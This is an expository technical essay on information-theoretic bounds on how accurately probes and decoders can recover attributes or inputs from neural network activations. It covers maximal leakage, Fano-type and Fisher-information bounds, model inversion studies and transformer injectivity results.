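L(X→Y) = max over U of log [best accuracy on U from Y / best accuracy on U without Y]

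The maximum covers attributes with any finite number of values, including random functions of the input and features that no researcher has thought of or labelled. Anyone who knows the leakage can therefore limit the accuracy of all probes for all attributes at once:

accuracy on U ≤ P_max(U) × 2^(L(X→Y))

The definition seems to require a search through every conceivable attribute. But for a finite set of inputs and readings, the leakage has a simple formula:

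L(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

The leakage is the logarithm of a sum over readings, in which each reading contributes the highest probability that any input gives it. If the view has no randomness, each reading that occurs contributes 1, so the leakage is the logarithm of the number of different readings. In the earlier example of eight on-off neurons and 1,024 values, the leakage is at most 8 bits, which limits accuracy to 25%, the same limit we got by counting the readings.

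The formula depends on which inputs can occur but not on their probabilities, so one calculation holds for every population with the same possible inputs. Esposito and colleagues stress this in their 2023 paper. Mutual information, however, can change when some kinds of text become more common. The population still affects P_max, since the most common value of an attribute may be more frequent in one dataset than in another.

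An observer may also take several readings, choosing each one based on the earlier ones. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, study the same situation in data analysis, where analysts use the result of one analysis to choose the next. The joint leakage of two readings is at most the leakage of the first plus the leakage of the second given the first. If each reading has a known maximum leakage whatever the earlier readings were, the total leakage is at most the sum of these maxima.

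### One noisy activation

Esposito and colleagues observe in the 2019 paper that leakage is relatively easy to compute when the randomness is independent added noise. Suppose an activation lies between −1 and 1, and the view adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Because the view is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The integrand at each reading y is the highest probability density that any allowed activation can give y.

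If y lies between −1 and 1, an activation equal to y gives it the peak density of the bell curve, 1/√(2π), or 0.399. This interval has length 2 and contributes 0.798. If y lies outside the interval, the nearest endpoint gives the highest density, and the two outer halves of the bell curve contribute ½ each. The total is 1.798, so

L = log₂ 1.80 ≈ 0.85 bits

For any yes-or-no attribute with equally common answers, a decoder's accuracy is at most ½ × 1.80, or 90%. The highest achievable accuracy is 84%, which occurs when the activation is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other.

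For an attribute with two equally common values, Fano's inequality gives a slightly tighter limit than maximal leakage. An activation between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so with noise of equal variance the view contains at most half a bit of mutual information. At least half a bit of uncertainty about the attribute remains, which limits accuracy to 89%. Maximal leakage gives the tighter limit when there are more possible values. For 16 equally common topics, it limits accuracy to 1.80/16, or 11%, while Fano's inequality with the same half a bit allows 34%.

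The leakage limit weakens quickly as activations are added. Two activations with independent noise, each free to take any value in its range, leak 1.69 bits, a factor of 3.23. Multiplying the 50% chance of guessing a balanced yes-or-no attribute by 3.23 gives more than 1, so the formula no longer limits accuracy. The mutual information limit also fails with two activations, because at half a bit each they can supply the one bit needed to determine the attribute. Even so, no decoder can be more than 92% accurate with these two activations, and the overlap bound of order ½ still gives a limit of 96%.

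The leakage limit fails here because it has to hold for every attribute. Two noisy activations could multiply the chance of guessing some attribute with many values by 3.23, but they can at most double the chance for an attribute with two equally likely values. With 16 equally likely topics, the limit on accuracy is 20% for two activations, and it exceeds 100% at five, where it no longer rules anything out. A layer of 512 such activations could leak 433 bits, so the limit rules out reliable recovery only for variables with more than 2^433 equally likely values. The exact content of a long input might have that many possible values, but topics, ages and parts of speech do not.

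The range of the activation matters as much as the noise. Esposito and colleagues work out the case in which the signal itself is Gaussian and therefore has no maximum. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, then

I_α = ½ log (1 + α)

The Rényi measure is half a bit at order 1 and grows without limit as the order rises, so the maximal leakage is infinite. Maximal leakage ignores how often inputs occur, so very large values count even though they are rare, and an observer can identify a large enough value despite the noise.

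An intermediate order then works best. For 16 equally common topics, Fano's inequality limits accuracy to 34%, order 2 limits it to 27%, and order 5 limits it to 22%. The simple formula gives a limit of 30% at order 20 and no limit from order 255 on. Higher orders always helped in the earlier table because it used the entropy of the topic itself. These limits instead use the information about the whole activation as a substitute, which becomes a poor one at high orders.

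### Recovering many attributes at once

Fano's inequality can be extremely loose when the hidden variable has many parts. Suppose a view reports 100 independent yes-or-no attributes, each with equally common answers, and gets each one wrong 11% of the time. Each report carries half a bit, so the view carries 50 of the 100 bits needed to determine them all. Fano's inequality then gives an upper limit of 51% on the probability that a decoder gets the whole set right. The best decoder accepts every report, and all 100 are correct with probability 0.89^100, or about 9 in a million. The simple formula at order 2 gives a limit of 20 in a million.

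Limits of this kind are known as strong converse bounds. If a view consists of n independent parts and the decoder has to recover R bits per part, Fano's inequality shows only that accuracy must stay below about I/R, where I is the mutual information per part. Because Sibson mutual information adds up over independent parts, the simple formula gives

1 − ε ≤ 2^(−n × (α−1)/α × (R − I_α))

Here R is the number of bits needed per part when all combinations are equally common, and I_α is the Sibson mutual information of order α per part. If I_α is finite for some α above 1, it approaches I as α falls towards 1. So if R exceeds I, the exponent is negative for some α slightly above 1, and accuracy falls exponentially towards zero as n grows.

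The same limit can be understood through hypothesis testing, the problem of deciding which of two explanations produced some data. Here, a tester sees a value of Z and a view, and must decide whether they are a real pair or an independent one. Any decoder provides a test, which accepts the pair as real if the decoder's guess matches the value. If Z has M equally common values, this test wrongly accepts an independent pair with probability 1/M. The survey by Esposito and colleagues includes a theorem that a test will eventually reject almost all real pairs if its rate of wrongly accepting independent pairs must shrink faster than 2^(−n × I_α). When Z has 2^(nR) equally common values, the decoder's test has a wrong acceptance rate of 2^(−nR), which shrinks faster than that if R exceeds I_α.

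Sason and Verdú also describe the meta-converse, a bound by Polyanskiy and colleagues that uses the best possible test directly instead of summarising the data in an entropy. It can be exact with a suitable reference distribution. But as with the infinite-order bound, finding the best test requires detailed knowledge of how the view depends on Z.

These bounds improve greatly on Fano's inequality only when the information is spread over many parts whose errors are largely independent. A view that reveals all 100 answers half the time and is otherwise blank also carries 50 bits, but the best decoder gets the whole set right almost exactly half the time, so the 51% limit from Fano's inequality is nearly correct. Sibson mutual information of order 2 is 69 bits for the view with scattered errors and 98 bits for the all-or-nothing view.

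The ranking reverses if the decoder has to answer only one of the 100 questions. The view with scattered errors then allows 89% accuracy and the all-or-nothing view 75%. Probes for Othello-GPT guess the board one tile at a time, so their accuracy doesn't determine how often a decoder could recover the whole board. If a decoder were right about each of the 64 tiles 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right 27% of the time. If the errors all fell on the same few boards, it could get as many as 98% of boards right.

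## What are the limits for continuous variables and approximate answers?

The limits so far count each guess as right or wrong. That doesn't suit a probe that predicts a number, such as the year a text describes or the latitude of a city it mentions, because almost no guess will be exactly right. Researchers usually score such a probe by its average squared error, or by R², the share of the variable's variance that the guesses explain:

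R² = 1 − E(Z − Ẑ)² / Var(Z)

E stands for the average over the population. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always outputs the mean of Z has an R² of 0.

For each reading y of the view Y, the best decoder under squared error outputs the mean of Z given y. Its expected squared error for that reading is the remaining variance, Var(Z|Y=y). The average of this variance over all readings is the lowest mean squared error any decoder can reach, just as the Bayes error is the lowest error rate any decoder can reach when guesses are either right or wrong.

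### From entropy to squared error

A continuous variable has a probability density p(z) instead of a list of probabilities, and its differential entropy is

h(Z) = ∫ p(z) ln 1/p(z) dz

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Differential entropy can be negative, and it depends on the units of the variable. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100. Mutual information, h(Z) − h(Z|Y), is the difference between two differential entropies of Z, so it doesn't depend on the units of Z.

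Of all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, ½ ln(2πe × variance). The variance that remains after any reading is therefore at least e^(2h(Z|Y=y))/(2πe). The exponential function curves upwards, so its average over all readings is at least its value at the average entropy. Hence, for every decoder,

E(Z − Ẑ)² ≥ e^(2h(Z|Y)) / (2πe)

If Z itself is Gaussian, then h(Z) = ½ ln(2πe Var(Z)). Substituting h(Z|Y) = h(Z) − I(Z;Y) and converting to bits gives a ceiling on R²:

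R² ≤ 1 − 2^(−2I(Z;Y))

Half a bit allows an R² of at most 0.5, 1 bit at most 0.75 and 2 bits at most 0.94. Each further bit divides the smallest possible unexplained variance by four. Conversely, an R² of 0.6 needs at least ½ log₂(1/0.4), or 0.66 bits, and an R² of 0.99 needs at least 3.32 bits.

A view that adds independent Gaussian noise with a third of Z's variance carries exactly 1 bit and reaches the ceiling of 0.75. A view that shows only whether Z is above or below its mean also carries 1 bit, but allows an R² of only 0.64. If Z has mean zero and a view shows its size but not its sign, the mutual information is infinite, but R² is 0. Positive and negative values are equally likely at every reading, so the best guess is always zero. H(Z|Y) gives an upper bound on the Bayes error for right-or-wrong guesses, but there is no similar bound for squared error. A low R² is therefore poor evidence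 that a view carries little information.

The formula with 2^(−2I) also depends on Z being Gaussian. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability takes 1 bit to determine, so 1 bit allows an R² of 1. For a variable uniformly distributed over an interval, the entropy bound is R² ≤ 1 − 0.70 × 2^(−2I), which gives 0.82 at 1 bit. For a view that carries no information, the bound gives 0.30, although the true maximum is 0.

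Rate-distortion theory handles any distribution and any measure of error. It defines R(D) as the least mutual information between a variable and a guess whose average error is at most D. By the data-processing inequality, a view must carry at least R(D) bits about the variable to permit such a guess. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses this argument to bound how accurately an attacker can reconstruct an input from what a quantised model reveals. The bound does not apply to an attacker who wants a typical picture of some person, because that does not require matching a particular input.

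The entropy bound extends to a whole input X of d numbers, where the average error per number is at least e^(2h(X|Y)/d)/(2πe). The proof needs one more step, which *WARP* (2025) sets out. It relates the total variance, which is a sum, to the entropy, which depends on a product, using the fact that an arithmetic mean is never less than a geometric mean.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, apply the bound to systems in which a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations, with added noise, to a server. They model the activations as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, which lets them compute an upper limit on the information that survives the noise. Training the network to lower this limit, on top of existing defences, made inputs harder to reconstruct, with average gains of 12.9%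 to 48.2%. The guaranteed error also depends on h(X), a fixed property of the data that is hard to measure for images, so the method can help compare two encoders but doesn't show how much error either one guarantees. Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Lower Bound on the Generalization Error of Autoencoders*, point out that the direct bound drops to zero when the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input, or when the encoder has no noise.

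### From Fisher information to squared error

Computing h(Z|Y) requires the distribution of Z at every reading. Fisher information requires only how sharply the distribution of the view changes when Z changes slightly:

F(z) = E[(∂/∂z ln P(y|z))²]

The average is over the readings that z can produce. If the view is f(z) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², then F(z) = f′(z)²/σ², which is large when f changes steeply with z and the noise is weak.

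The Cramér-Rao bound states that a decoder has a squared error of at least 1/F(z) if it is unbiased, meaning that its guesses average out to the true value for every z. Most good decoders are biased, because they lean towards common values. Even a decoder that ignores the view and outputs the mean has a squared error of only Var(Z), however small F(z) is. In 1968, Harry Van Trees published an inequality that covers every decoder by adding a term J for what is known about Z in advance:

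E(Z − Ẑ)² ≥ 1 / (E F(Z) + J), where J = E[(d/dz ln p(z))²]

The proof multiplies the decoder's error, Ẑ − Z, by the slope of the log of the joint density of Z and Y. Integration by parts shows that this product averages 1 if p(z) falls to zero at the ends of its range. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average squared error times the average squared slope is then at least 1. The average squared slope is E F(Z) + J. *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hajek and Le Cam* (2024) shows that the result is a Cramér-Rao bound for a suitably chosen model.

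For a Gaussian variable with variance 1 and noise of variance ⅓, F = 3 and J = 1. The squared error is at least ¼, which again gives an R² of at most 0.75. In general, the entropy bound is at least as tight. Efroimovich proved in 1980 that

e^(2h(Z|Y)) / (2πe) ≥ 1 / (E F(Z) + J)

*A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors* (2019) describes this result as less widely known than van Trees's and notes that it also gives an upper bound on mutual information. *$L_q$ Lower Bounds on Distributed Estimation via Fisher Information* (2024) uses the result to bound other powers of the error, including the average absolute error. The weaker inequality has the advantage that experimenters can compute F from the network's slopes, which they know.

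### Reconstructing inputs from noisy activations

At the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Maeng, Guo and colleagues, in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*, used van Trees's inequality to limit how well anyone can reconstruct an image from noisy activations. They average the Fisher information over the d pixels and call the result diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL. The average squared error per pixel is then at least

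1 / (E[dFIL(X)] + Tr(J)/d)

where J is now a matrix and Tr(J)/d is its average over the pixels. The attacker may know everything about the encoder except the random noise, and may use any knowledge of what images look like. The encoder must be smooth and random, so Maeng and colleagues replaced operations with sharp corners, such as ReLU, and added Gaussian noise to the output. The limit holds only on average over a population of images. For any single image, some decoder outputs exactly that image whatever it receives.

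They first tested the limit on artificial Gaussian data, for which they could calculate J. An unbiased attack matched the Cramér-Rao bound. An attack that used the distribution of the data beat that bound but stayed within the new one.

For real images, Maeng and colleagues had to estimate J from samples, after adding noise to every image to smooth the distribution. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated limit held on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. When the standard deviation was 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 achieved a lower error than the estimated limit. This does not contradict the theorem, because the limit was calculated from an estimate of J. They suspect that the estimate failed because natural images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, where the density changes very quickly.

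A reconstruction can have a large pixel error and still reveal much about the original image. In one test, an attack built on an image generator received an encoding with 1/dFIL of about 50. It returned a white car on a red background, as in the original, but the car had a different design. In another test, Maeng and colleagues split an image classifier in the middle and added enough noise to bring 1/dFIL to 10. The second half still classified 91.35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.70% for the original network. A probe for the class could evidently do well on activations that do not permit an accurate copy of the image.

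The bound can also be far too low, because dFIL averages over directions that the encoder treats very differently. Take an input of two independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1, and an encoder that passes on the first with Fisher information 100 and drops the second. The formula gives a minimum error of 1/51, or 0.02. The true minimum is 0.505, since a decoder can only guess the mean of the second number. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, fix this by inverting the whole Fisher information matrix before averaging, which gives 0.505 in this example. Their version for encoders without noise gives 0.5 here, but it is above zero only if the encoder ignores the same directions for practically every input. They also extend the approach to errors measured after transforming the input, such as scores of how similar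 two images look.

### When a close guess counts as correct

Squared error is not the only way to score a near miss. An experimenter may accept any guess within a fixed distance t of the true value. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, adapted Fano's inequality to this rule:

h(ε_t) + ε_t log((M − N_min)/N_max) + log N_max ≥ H(Z|Y)

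Here ε_t is the probability that the guess misses by more than t, h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and N_max and N_min are the largest and smallest numbers of values within t of any one value. The proof follows the classical one, except that the indicator now shows whether the guess is within t of the true value. An exactly correct guess leaves no uncertainty, but a close one can leave up to N_max possible values, which adds the term log N_max.

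Suppose texts come equally often from each of 128 years, and a view carries 2 of the 7 bits that identify the year. Fano's inequality implies that any decoder gets the exact year wrong at least 57% of the time. If a guess within three years counts as correct, N_max is 7, N_min is 4, and the lower bound on the error falls to 31%. The actual error can be much higher. For example, a view that reveals only which block of 32 years a text comes from also carries 2 bits, but its best decoder misses by more than three years 78% of the time.

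*How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) applies the classical inequality, which lacks the extra term, to the reconstruction of inputs. It argues that the inequality still holds when success means semantic similarity, as long as the error probability is redefined to match. The earlier coarse view of 16 topics, which shows only a text's field, is a counterexample. The weak form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 0.25, but a decoder can succeed every time if any topic in the right field counts as similar enough. Duchi and Wainwright's version gives the correct minimum of zero, because N_max is 4 and log N_max accounts for both bits of leftover uncertainty.

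For a variable spread evenly over a continuous region, they replace the count of values with a ratio of volumes:

ε_t ≥ 1 − (I(Z;Y) + 1) / log(V/V_t)

Here V is the volume of the region, and V_t is the largest part of that volume that lies within distance t of a single point. The bound also limits squared error, because each error of at least t contributes at least t², but the resulting limit is weak. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 and a view that carries 2 bits, the best choice of t shows only that the squared error is at least about 0.0003, while the entropy bound gives a minimum of 0.0037.

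Braun and Pokutta (2015), in *An information diffusion Fano inequality*, allow any rule for which guesses are acceptable. The guess doesn't even have to be the same kind of object as Z: it could be a range or a description. Let p_max be the highest probability that a fixed guess, chosen without the view, is acceptable. In its simplest form, their inequality is

P(acceptable) × log(1/p_max) ≤ I(Z;Y) + h(P(acceptable))

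When only exact matches count, p_max is the probability of the most common value, and the bound becomes the inequality that Polyanskiy and Wu prove. For a Gaussian variable, a blind guess is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the true value 20% of the time, and a view that carries 1 bit can raise this to at most 76%. With the Gaussian-noise view that reached the R² ceiling at 1 bit, the success rate is only 38%. Braun and Pokutta also prove a version for Rényi divergences of other orders.

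Some scores give partial credit, so no line separates acceptable guesses from the rest. Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026), in *Generalizing the Fano inequality further*, cover any loss between 0 and 1 with a simple device. They draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record whether it falls below the loss. The chance of a "yes" equals the average loss, so the argument for yes-or-no events applies again. If b is the decoder's average loss when the view is independent of Z, its average loss on real pairs is at least

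b − √(I(Z;Y)/2), with I in nats

With b = 0.5 and half a bit of information, the loss is at least 0.08. Solving the original inequality instead of this simplified form raises the lower bound to 0.11. The result also covers observers who choose each reading based on the earlier ones.

Bongole and colleagues use the same device to bound the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, which matters when rare failures do serious harm. Their explicit formula can be very loose. If a yes-or-no variable's two answers are equally common and the decoder has half a bit of information about it, the formula shows only that the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is at least 0.17. Fano's inequality already shows that the decoder is wrong at least 11% of the time, so the worst 5% are all errors and their average loss is 1.

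## Where does the noise come from if the network is deterministic?

Some views in the earlier examples were noisy, but a trained network in ordinary use adds no noise, so the same prompt always gives the same activations. If no two prompts ever produce identical activations, an experimenter could in principle look up the prompt from its activations, and the only limit on a probe would be the ambiguity of the text.

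### Different prompts, different activations

Several parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output. A normalisation layer, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry come out the same. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that because of such components, a language model cannot be inverted on arbitrary vectors, but it can still give each input in a finite set a different output. Prompts form a finite set because the vocabulary and the maximum length are both limited.

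Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). "Almost surely" means that the weight settings at which any two different prompts get the same vector have measure zero, so this happens with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

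The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic (a power series describes it exactly near any point), so the distance function is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, this can be done by switching off everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens). If they differ earlier, a single attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position.

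After any fixed number of gradient descent steps, the probability of a collision is still zero. Each step is a real-analytic map that is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it cannot move a whole region of possible weights onto the settings where prompts collide.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same last vector for every choice of weights, or almost every choice gives all prompts different last vectors. Before the first attention step, some prompts must share a last vector, because it contains only the last token and its position. The last vector can therefore gain information in the early layers until it identifies the whole prompt.

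Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code, and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs without finding a match. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

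### Rebuilding the prompt

Even if the activations determine the prompt, finding it could take impractically long. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore developed SIPIT, an algorithm that uses the network's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, whereas trying every whole prompt would take V^T. SIPIT chooses which candidates to try first using the gradient of the mismatch between the computed and observed vectors.

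SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour. The theorem also implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

A different search on the same model was less reliable. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the network's response matched the recorded vector, then chose a real token near it. On 10-token web texts, their standard setting checked up to 2,000 candidates per position and recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps, the rate rose to 97.5%. A fast setting with 100 candidates recovered 35% of web texts and 10%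 of Wikipedia sentences. SIPIT recovered all 100 web texts in their comparison of the methods.

The activations were equally informative in every setting, so the failures came from the search. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The algorithm could detect its mistakes because a wrong token does not reproduce the recorded vector. By the end of a text, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger after an error than in a correct recovery.

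If each prompt has its own activations, then A is a relabelling of X, and for every hidden variable Z

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X)

The Bayes error is the same whether the hidden variable is predicted from the input or from the activations, so any further loss must occur between the activations and the view. Pimentel and colleagues relied on an assumption to show this equality for BERT's word vectors, and the new theorem proves it for decoder-only models. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the result to a model's output, where two different prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses with probability zero.

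Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information does not explain why a probe fails. That holds for an Othello board, which the moves determine, but the text itself may lack the information needed to determine its writer's age.

The equality is a problem for methods that train a network to remove a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, from its activations. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) proved that a deterministic network whose layers are one-to-one cannot remove any information about the attribute. They then used automated machine-learning software to try to recover sensitive attributes from the output of eight methods on six datasets. For deterministic methods, the software's accuracy stayed well above chance at many or all settings. For methods that used randomness or coarse quantisation, accuracy fell towards chance as the penalty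 for keeping the attribute increased.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof treats weights as real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover any actual model. The evidence for actual models comes from the collision tests.

Some long prompts must collide, meaning that different prompts produce the same activation vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama-3.1-8B, possible prompts outnumber possible vectors once the prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the collisions may never affect a probe trained on real text.

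Von Strauss lists further gaps. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so ReLU networks fall slightly outside its scope because ReLU has a corner at zero. The argument about training does not cover clipping weights or gradients, or updating weights at low precision.

SIPIT's guarantee holds only if the error in each recorded vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Von Strauss measured how far the last vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, this distance shrank as prompts became longer. A small amount of noise could therefore erase a difference that exists in the exact activations.

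### The dispute over compression

The same problem came up in an earlier debate about how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked the mutual information between a layer and the input, and between the layer and the label, during training. A plot of one against the other is called an information plane. They reported that a network first fits the labels and then spends a long time compressing the input, and linked this compression to good performance on new data.

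*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained why the mutual information could not have fallen. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, I(X;A) is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input comes from a finite dataset, I(X;A) equals H(X) for almost all weights. The original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout training. The plotted values changed because the experimenters sorted each neuron's output into bins. With narrower bins, the curves approached 12 bits.

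Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron while the network ran, so that training could change the mutual information. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the network made 51 errors recognising handwritten digits, compared with 50 without noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it made about 2,200. The mutual information depended on how many groups of inputs remained distinguishable despite the noise. It fell in some training runs as the activations for inputs from the same class moved closer together. The earlier binned estimates had also measured this clustering.

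In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed the studies that followed, only some of which observed compression. He attributes much of what they measured to geometry, and notes that the standard deviation of added noise plays a similar role to bin width. He found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one.

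*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that Goldfeld's noise is part of the network, while the noise or bins in earlier studies were only part of the measurement. Noise inside the network reaches the later layers, so it limits what they can compute. Measurement noise limits only what an observer can learn, and that limit changes with the noise level the experimenter chooses.

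### How views lose information

Reading only some of the neurons may lose no information if their values are exact. The argument about the last vector also applies to a single coordinate, provided that some choice of weights gives that coordinate different values for the two prompts. Goldfeld and colleagues note that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations, even in a layer with few neurons.

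A neuron whose activation is stored in 16 bits carries at most 16 bits of information. That is enough to identify one of 16 topics, but the decoder might need a huge lookup table to map tiny differences in value to topics. When the activation is read at a coarser resolution, everything else in the text that affects the neuron acts as noise.

Quantisation, which rounds each value to one of a few levels, can discard most of the information about the prompt while keeping all of the information about a concept. Geiger illustrates this with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, where identifying the input takes 9 bits and identifying the class takes 2. If the activations form four tight clusters, and the rounding bins are wider than the clusters but narrower than the gaps between them, the rounded values contain only the 2 bits that identify the class. If the bins are wider than the gaps,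 most inputs fall into the same bin and almost no information remains. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, no two prompts in his sample had the same rounded activations. At 4 bits, a small number did, mostly in the deeper layers.

With added Gaussian noise, the information depends on the strength of the signal and the number of neurons. Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, calculated the most that training could achieve. For a single linear layer whose inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1, their formula reduces to

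I(X;Y) ≤ (n/2) log (1 + F/(nσ²))

In this formula, n is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons, σ² is the noise variance, and F is the maximum sum of the squared weights. With 16 inputs, 16 neurons, F = 16 and σ² = 1, the limit is 8 bits, or half a bit per neuron. As the noise shrinks to zero, the limit grows without bound, as expected for exact activations. In a deeper, fully connected network, the narrowest layer has the most influence on the limit.

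Sparse autoencoders lose information in another way. They approximate an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands. Researchers use the list of weights, called a code, because they hope each entry will correspond to a single concept. A common version, TopK, keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which used codes with 64 nonzero entries per token, notes that this step destroys some information. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), codes with more nonzero entries led to better probes. But when training data were plentiful and balanced, adding probes on codes to a set of ordinary probes slightly lowered performance.

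The loss may hardly matter for a particular concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares probes on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B across eight datasets. Accuracy was 92.21% on both the raw activations and TopK codes, and 92.38% on another kind of sparse code, which requires a separate optimisation for each input. The difference of 0.17 points is about as large as the reported uncertainty. If the difference is real, the probe on raw activations was not the best possible decoder, because a code computed from the activations cannot contain more information than they do. Despite the equal accuracy on raw activations and TopK codes, the codes could still have lost information that neither probe used.

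### One concept in Gaussian noise

In the earlier example, the activation is +1 for one value of a balanced yes-or-no concept and −1 for the other, and we see it through Gaussian noise with variance 1. The Bayes error is 0.16, the chance that the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. The reading carries 0.49 bits about the concept and leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty, so Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.115 on the error.

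Fano's inequality gives a lower number because some readings identify the value more reliably than others. A reading of 0 leaves both values equally likely, while a reading of 3 makes one value about 400 times as likely as the other.

Suppose the concept shifts 16 coordinates by the same amount, each with its own independent noise. The average of the 16 readings still shifts by ±1, but the standard deviation of its noise falls to ¼. The decoder now makes an error only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Each coordinate alone carries 0.49 bits about the concept, but all 16 together carry just under 1 bit, because the concept has only 1 bit of entropy. The readings are therefore largely redundant, which lets the decoder cancel most of the noise.

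The error depends on the sum of the squared shifts divided by the variance of the noise, so adding coordinates helps only if that sum grows. If each of the 16 coordinates shifted by only ±¼, the sum would be 1, as for the single coordinate, and the error would stay at 0.16.

### Noise that does not average out

Averaging works because the noise in one coordinate is unrelated to the noise in the others. In the cortex, the noise in different neurons can be related, because they receive their signals from a smaller population of neurons and, as *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains, inherit the noise in those signals. A decoder cannot distinguish this noise from a change in what the animal sees or hears, and averaging over more cortical neurons does not remove it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* states the general principle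 that the brain cannot have more information than it receives.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives a formula for this effect and credits the idea to Moreno-Bote and colleagues:

I_N = I₀ / (1 + c I₀)

I_N, the linear Fisher information of N neurons, measures how far their average responses shift compared with the noise. I₀ is its value without the inherited noise, and c is the variance of the noise that points in the same direction as the signal. Even if I₀ grows without limit as neurons are added, I_N never exceeds 1/c.

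The same formula applies to the binary concept. If the noise variance of each coordinate stays at 1 but a tenth of it is shared by all the coordinates, the Bayes error changes as follows.

| Number of coordinates | Bayes error, independent noise | Bayes error, one tenth of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 0.57% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.15% |
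| 512 | practically 0 | 0.09% |

With shared noise, no number of coordinates can bring the error below 0.08%, which is what ten coordinates with independent noise would achieve.

Correlated noise does this damage only if it points the same way as the signal. Suppose the concept raises eight coordinates and lowers the other eight, while the shared noise still moves all 16 in the same direction. The decoder can cancel the shared noise by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The error rate is then about 1 in 100,000, lower than with fully independent noise.

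The aligned part of the noise is hard to measure in real brains because other correlations are much larger. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looked for it indirectly. The study recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice watching moving patterns, and examined how the information grew with the number of neurons. Correlations in the noise reduced the information even in populations of this size.

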